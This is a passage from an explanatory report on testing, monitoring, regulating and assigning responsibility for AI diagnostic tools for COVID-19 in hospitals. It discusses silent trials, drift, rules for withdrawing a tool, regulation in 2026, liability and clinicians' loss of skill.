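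The fall from 0.97 to 0.92 mostly reflects a difference in the patients and has little to do with drift during the pandemic. Most patients in the first evaluation came from 2019 and included people with every kind of illness, who were easy to tell apart from COVID-19 patients. The 2020 patients had all had a COVID-19 test, often because they had symptoms. Roland and colleagues suspect that people with such symptoms have similar blood results whether or not they are infected.

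The further fall to 0.81 is better evidence of drift, and all six kinds of model became less accurate. But the models were also trained on fewer infected patients, roughly 230 instead of 620, because most of the hospital's cases came in the last two months of the year. The smaller training set may therefore explain some of the fall.

Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem by testing the same model in two successive months. In most months from June to December 2020, the AUC was lower than in the previous month's test. For December, however, Roland and colleagues report that the November test significantly underestimated the AUC. Even a month-old check can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's performance.

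Roland and colleagues recommend retesting and retraining models often, and giving recent patients more weight in the training. Both require a steady supply of new RT-PCR results. *Online unsupervised Learning for domain shift in COVID-19 CT scan datasets* (2021) describes a program meant to avoid that requirement by adapting to new scans without knowing the diagnoses. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 77% on one unfamiliar set of scans but fell from 63% to 53% on another. The margins of error imply about 30 cases in each set, so each change amounts to about three cases and could be due to chance. A hospital has no good reason to let a diagnostic tool retrain itself like this, since it could become worse without anyone noticing.

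### Testing before doctors see the results

The first step is to write down what the tool is for. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from another specialty, recommends that hospitals specify the patients, the expected benefit, the failures they would not accept and the conditions in which staff should not use the tool. For COVID-19, a hospital might let staff use the tool to decide who gets the next single room, but never in place of a swab test.

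The hospital can then run a silent trial, in which the software analyses every eligible patient but staff do not see the output. The Oxford blood-test pilot worked this way. In a silent trial, a wrong score cannot harm anyone or influence which patients get a swab. The trial should include blurred images and incomplete blood results, because these will occur in daily use. The trial also shows how often the software fails to give a result and how long each result takes.

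The length of the trial depends on the number of infected patients, since sensitivity can only be measured in them. The table shows how precisely a hospital could estimate sensitivity if the tool caught 80% of infected patients. The intervals come from Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Infected patients in the trial | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Suspected patients needed at 30% infected | At 3% infected |
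|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 33 | 333 |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 333 | 3,333 |
| 300 | 240 | 75–84% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If a hospital tested the tool on 1,000 patients in a month when only 30 of them were infected, it still could not tell whether the tool misses 10% of infections or more than a third. Specificity is much easier to measure because the other 970 patients are uninfected. A month with few infections can therefore show that a tool gives few false positives, but not that its negative results are safe to rely on.

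The next step is to set the threshold on local patients, with the developers' threshold as a starting point. *COVID-19 diagnosis by routine blood tests using machine learning* reports a threshold with 81.9% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity. Because the data included only 160 infected patients, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 75% to 87%, and it doesn't account for any loss of accuracy at another hospital. The hospital should then check its chosen threshold on patients who arrived later, because a threshold tends to perform better on the patients used to choose it than on new ones.

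The hospital also needs separate results for groups of patients, since some X-ray programs missed more infections in women and could not detect the disease in current smokers. These results are less certain than the overall results because each group has fewer patients. If 15 of the 30 infected patients are women and the tool detects 12 of them, its sensitivity for women could be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Several hospitals could pool their results, but only if they use the same version of the software and similar equipment.

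### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once doctors can see the tool's results, acting on them can distort measurements of its accuracy. Under the proposal for the blood-test model, every flagged patient would have an RT-PCR test to confirm the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital tested only the flagged patients in the example with 1,000 patients and 300 infections. It would find 213 infections, all flagged by the tool, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because it would not have counted the other 87 infected patients.

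The safest solution is to swab every suspected patient whatever the score. If tests are scarce, the hospital can swab all flagged patients and a random fifth of the cleared ones. In the example, that fifth would contain about 17 infected patients. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 85 missed infections, close to the true 87. The sample has to be random because if doctors choose whom to swab, they will pick patients whose result they already doubt.

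It takes time to collect enough RT-PCR results to measure sensitivity, so a hospital also needs faster warning signs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, recommends tracking missing data and how often clinicians override the software, along with its accuracy. The share of patients flagged can also be useful, because a new X-ray machine can make it jump within a day. The share can also rise because a wave has begun, so the hospital would need to investigate to find the cause.

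A withdrawal rule sets in advance which results will lead the hospital to switch the tool off. For example, a hospital might suspend a tool if it missed 10 or more of the latest 30 infections. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss that many by chance in about 6% of groups of 30 infections. If its sensitivity had fallen to 60%, it would do so in 82% of groups. Raising the threshold to 12 misses would cut unnecessary suspensions to about 1% of groups, but would detect the fall in only 57%.

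If the hospital sees 20 suspected patients a day, it would reach 30 infections in five days when 30% of those patients are infected and in 50 days when 3% are. The rule therefore works fastest during a wave, when a fault would do the most harm.

No accepted standard exists for such rules. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse and varied. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action as a question researchers still have to answer. Each hospital therefore has to set its own limits, based on how many missed cases it can tolerate.

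Hospitals can restrict what a tool does instead of switching it off completely. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of authority, from giving information to managing care independently. They would reduce or suspend a system's authority when the conditions for its safe use no longer hold. If a hospital came to doubt a COVID-19 tool, for example, the tool could still suggest which X-rays to read first but would have no role in decisions to end isolation.

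Software updates need the same caution, because a new version is in effect a new tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends deciding beforehand how to test an update and keeping a way to restore the previous version. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, from Australia's NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, advises keeping a register of each tool's version, installation date, last review and responsible staff. Without such a record, a hospital that discovers a fault cannot work out which patients it affected.

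### Emergency rules and imaging guidance in 2020 and 2021

Few hospitals had time for all these checks in the first wave, and regulators relaxed some of their own. In April 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it did not intend to object if companies made certain changes to imaging systems and image-analysis software without the usual advance review, as long as the changes did not create undue risk. Under this approach, called enforcement discretion, the legal requirement remains but the agency chooses not to enforce it.

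The FDA could also grant an emergency use authorisation, which has a lower standard than ordinary approval. A company has to show that its product may be effective and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. In March 2021, the agency authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor for screening, but not diagnosis. The monitor is an armband whose software looks for signs of abnormal blood clotting in people without symptoms.

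In Europe, a medical device needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets the legal requirements. Under the rules in force at the start of the pandemic, manufacturers could place much of their software in the lowest risk class and apply the mark without outside review. Stricter rules, which require an outside body to assess most diagnostic software, were due in May 2020, but in April the European Union postponed them for a year so that companies and authorities could concentrate on the pandemic. A COVID-19 program could therefore carry a CE mark in 2020 without anyone outside the company having checked its accuracy.

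Professional bodies were more cautious about the scans themselves. In March 2020, the American College of Radiology advised against using CT to screen for COVID-19 or as the first test to diagnose it, partly because cleaning the scanner room after each suspected patient kept other patients waiting. In April, the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, advised against imaging patients with mild symptoms unless they were likely to get worse. It accepted imaging to triage sicker patients where tests were scarce, as WHO did in June.

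### Speed or more evidence

In June 2020, Unberath and colleagues proposed special committees and standard applications for research on medical software, so that developers could start sooner without skipping ethical review. Ethics boards, which must approve research on patient records, could take several weeks to decide and were giving priority to trials of treatments. The epidemic had begun in late December, but papers on software for reading COVID-19 images became numerous only in late April, after the first wave had peaked in many places.

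Waiting also puts patients at risk. Suppose that 30% of suspected patients are infected and that a hospital has only four-bed bays. The table shows the chance that an uninfected patient shares a bay with at least one infected person if staff put flagged and cleared patients in separate bays and otherwise fill the beds at random.

| How staff sort patients | Chance of sharing with an infected patient |
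|---|---|
| No sorting | 66% |
| Tool with 71% sensitivity and 92% specificity | 37% |
| Tool with 65% sensitivity and 65% specificity | 59% |

The better tool nearly halves the risk, although it misses almost a third of infections. This is a strong argument for using an imperfect tool in a hospital without fast tests or single rooms. The weaker tool, which has BlueDocAI's accuracy in South Carolina, reduces the risk very little. In practice, doctors already sorted patients by symptoms and exposure, so even the better tool would have added less than the table suggests.

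The case for delay is that a hospital cannot tell in advance whether it has bought a useful tool or a useless one, since DeepCOVID-XR and BlueDocAI both came with claims of matching radiologists. A useless tool also does harm if it makes staff less careful, for instance by no longer ordering second swabs or by placing cleared patients in bays they would otherwise have kept empty.

A short silent trial settles much of this disagreement. A hospital that sees 20 suspected patients a day, 30% of them infected, would have 100 infected patients after about 17 days, enough to estimate the tool's sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. Two or three weeks is a reasonable wait during a wave that lasts for months. When infections are rare, the same trial takes more than five months, but the hospital then needs the tool less.

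### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the main question is whether decision support software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some of this software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is excluded. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that this guidance replaced a 2022 version, but the law firm Covington does not consider it a fundamental loosening of the rules.

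Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four criteria that software must meet to fall outside device regulation. It must not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or similar equipment. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the reasons for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

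A program that estimates the probability of COVID-19 from an X-ray or CT scan fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. It is less clear whether the other tools are devices. CURIAL-Rapide uses finished blood counts rather than raw signals, so it might pass the first criterion, but a doctor could hardly review how a model made of many small decision trees reached its result. CORAL's rules are easy to follow, but the version in Boston did not show clinicians its score. A company selling such a system would probably have to show doctors more about how the system reached its result to stay outside the device rules.

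Regulatory clearance is limited evidence that a device benefits patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Searches linked only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and three to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. The searches may have missed some trials, but even if there were several times as many, the great majority of devices would lack such evidence.

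The European Union regulates medical AI under its medical device rules and the AI Act, a general law that sets extra duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. For high-risk AI in products, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) confirms that this group includes medical technology.

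Hospital software is still regulated during the delay, under the device rules. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, had asked for the postponement but did not get a separate regime for medical products. Both sets of law may still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

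Britain also regulates medical AI under its existing device rules, but is considering larger changes. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on the subject. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% did not think the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). They chose to respond, so the figure does not measure general opinion. HTN reports that the commission also found that companies often declare their AI products to be in the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. European marking had the same weakness in 2020.

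The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises them. New AI models would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had performed safely. Regulators would monitor devices for as long as they were in use and have stronger powers to act when one fell short. Patients would be able to look up safety problems with a particular device. The proposals address drift more directly than a single approval can, but they are not yet law, and the government had not formally responded when the report appeared.

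If a company has to seek approval each time it retrains a model, it may leave an outdated version in use. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them before it gets approval. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) recommends clear guidance on these plans, after a programme in which the agency tried out regulatory approaches with developers. For a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from blood tests, such a plan could allow monthly retraining as long as each new version passed the same evaluation on recent patients.

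### Oversight after launch

Approval does not show how well a tool will work on a hospital's own patients, so much of the responsibility for monitoring falls on the hospital. The available evidence suggests few hospitals have a formal system for this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool afterwards.

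The finding does not support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Researchers may have left out arrangements that existed, especially if their paper was about accuracy. With only twelve studies, as many as a quarter of such projects could have formal oversight, even if the studies were a random sample.

However, another review supports the same conclusion. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI systems in live use and describes institutions' capacity to monitor and govern them as uneven and underdeveloped.

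Clinicians can notice problems that do not show up in the figures. A nurse may see that the tool keeps clearing patients from one care home, or a radiologist may notice that its alarms tend to come from images taken on a new portable X-ray machine. Such reports are useful only if someone is responsible for collecting them and has the authority to suspend the tool. Having a doctor look at each result does not provide this oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a human check fails when clinicians cannot detect the errors or have no time to look for them. In the experiments with wrong advice, even experienced radiologists missed many errors.

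### Who is responsible for an error

Several parties may have contributed to a missed case. The developer may have reported an accuracy that depended on unsuitable controls, the hospital may have kept a threshold that did not suit its patients, and the doctor may have ignored the fact that the patient's husband was infected. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability from a clinician's professional accountability, the hospital's management of the tool and the regulator's oversight. Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly taken on these duties, even though the law still applies.

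In a November 2026 brief, the American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, assigned separate responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This division makes sense because a doctor can check a patient's history during a shift but cannot check the training data or measure the system's sensitivity at that hospital. However, the association also has an interest in limiting its members' responsibility.

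In a US negligence case, the court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have, so neither following a tool nor overriding it automatically protects the doctor. A doctor who sends a feverish patient with a known exposure to an open ward because the software gave a low score may fail that standard. Overriding a correct alarm without a reason is also hard to defend.

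To study how jurors might react, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented cases where a treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it. The results are only a rough guide to how jurors would judge cases about COVID-19 diagnosis, because the invented cases concerned drug doses and real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

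Fear of blame could make doctors rely too much on the tool. This may have happened in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues when radiologists thought the program's result would stay on record. A hospital could reduce this pressure by letting doctors record a short reason for overriding the tool and by making clear that it will judge them on that reason, not for disagreeing with the tool.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational help in dealing with errors or uncertainty. Eight clinicians are too few to represent the whole country, but a hospital can address this gap before launch by naming the person to call when the tool seems wrong.

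### Loss of skill

Doctors who use a tool every day may become worse at working without it. If a hospital suspends the tool during a COVID-19 wave, its doctors must still be able to sort patients themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

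The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software alerting them, a habit that could fade once it was gone.

None of the COVID-19 studies described here measured loss of skill. Most followed clinicians for a few sessions or weeks, and many of the tools were in use only briefly. A hospital could test for skill loss by having doctors read a small set of X-rays without help every few months and comparing their readings with RT-PCR results. Having doctors record a first answer before they see the tool's advice would provide similar information during ordinary work and keep them in practice.
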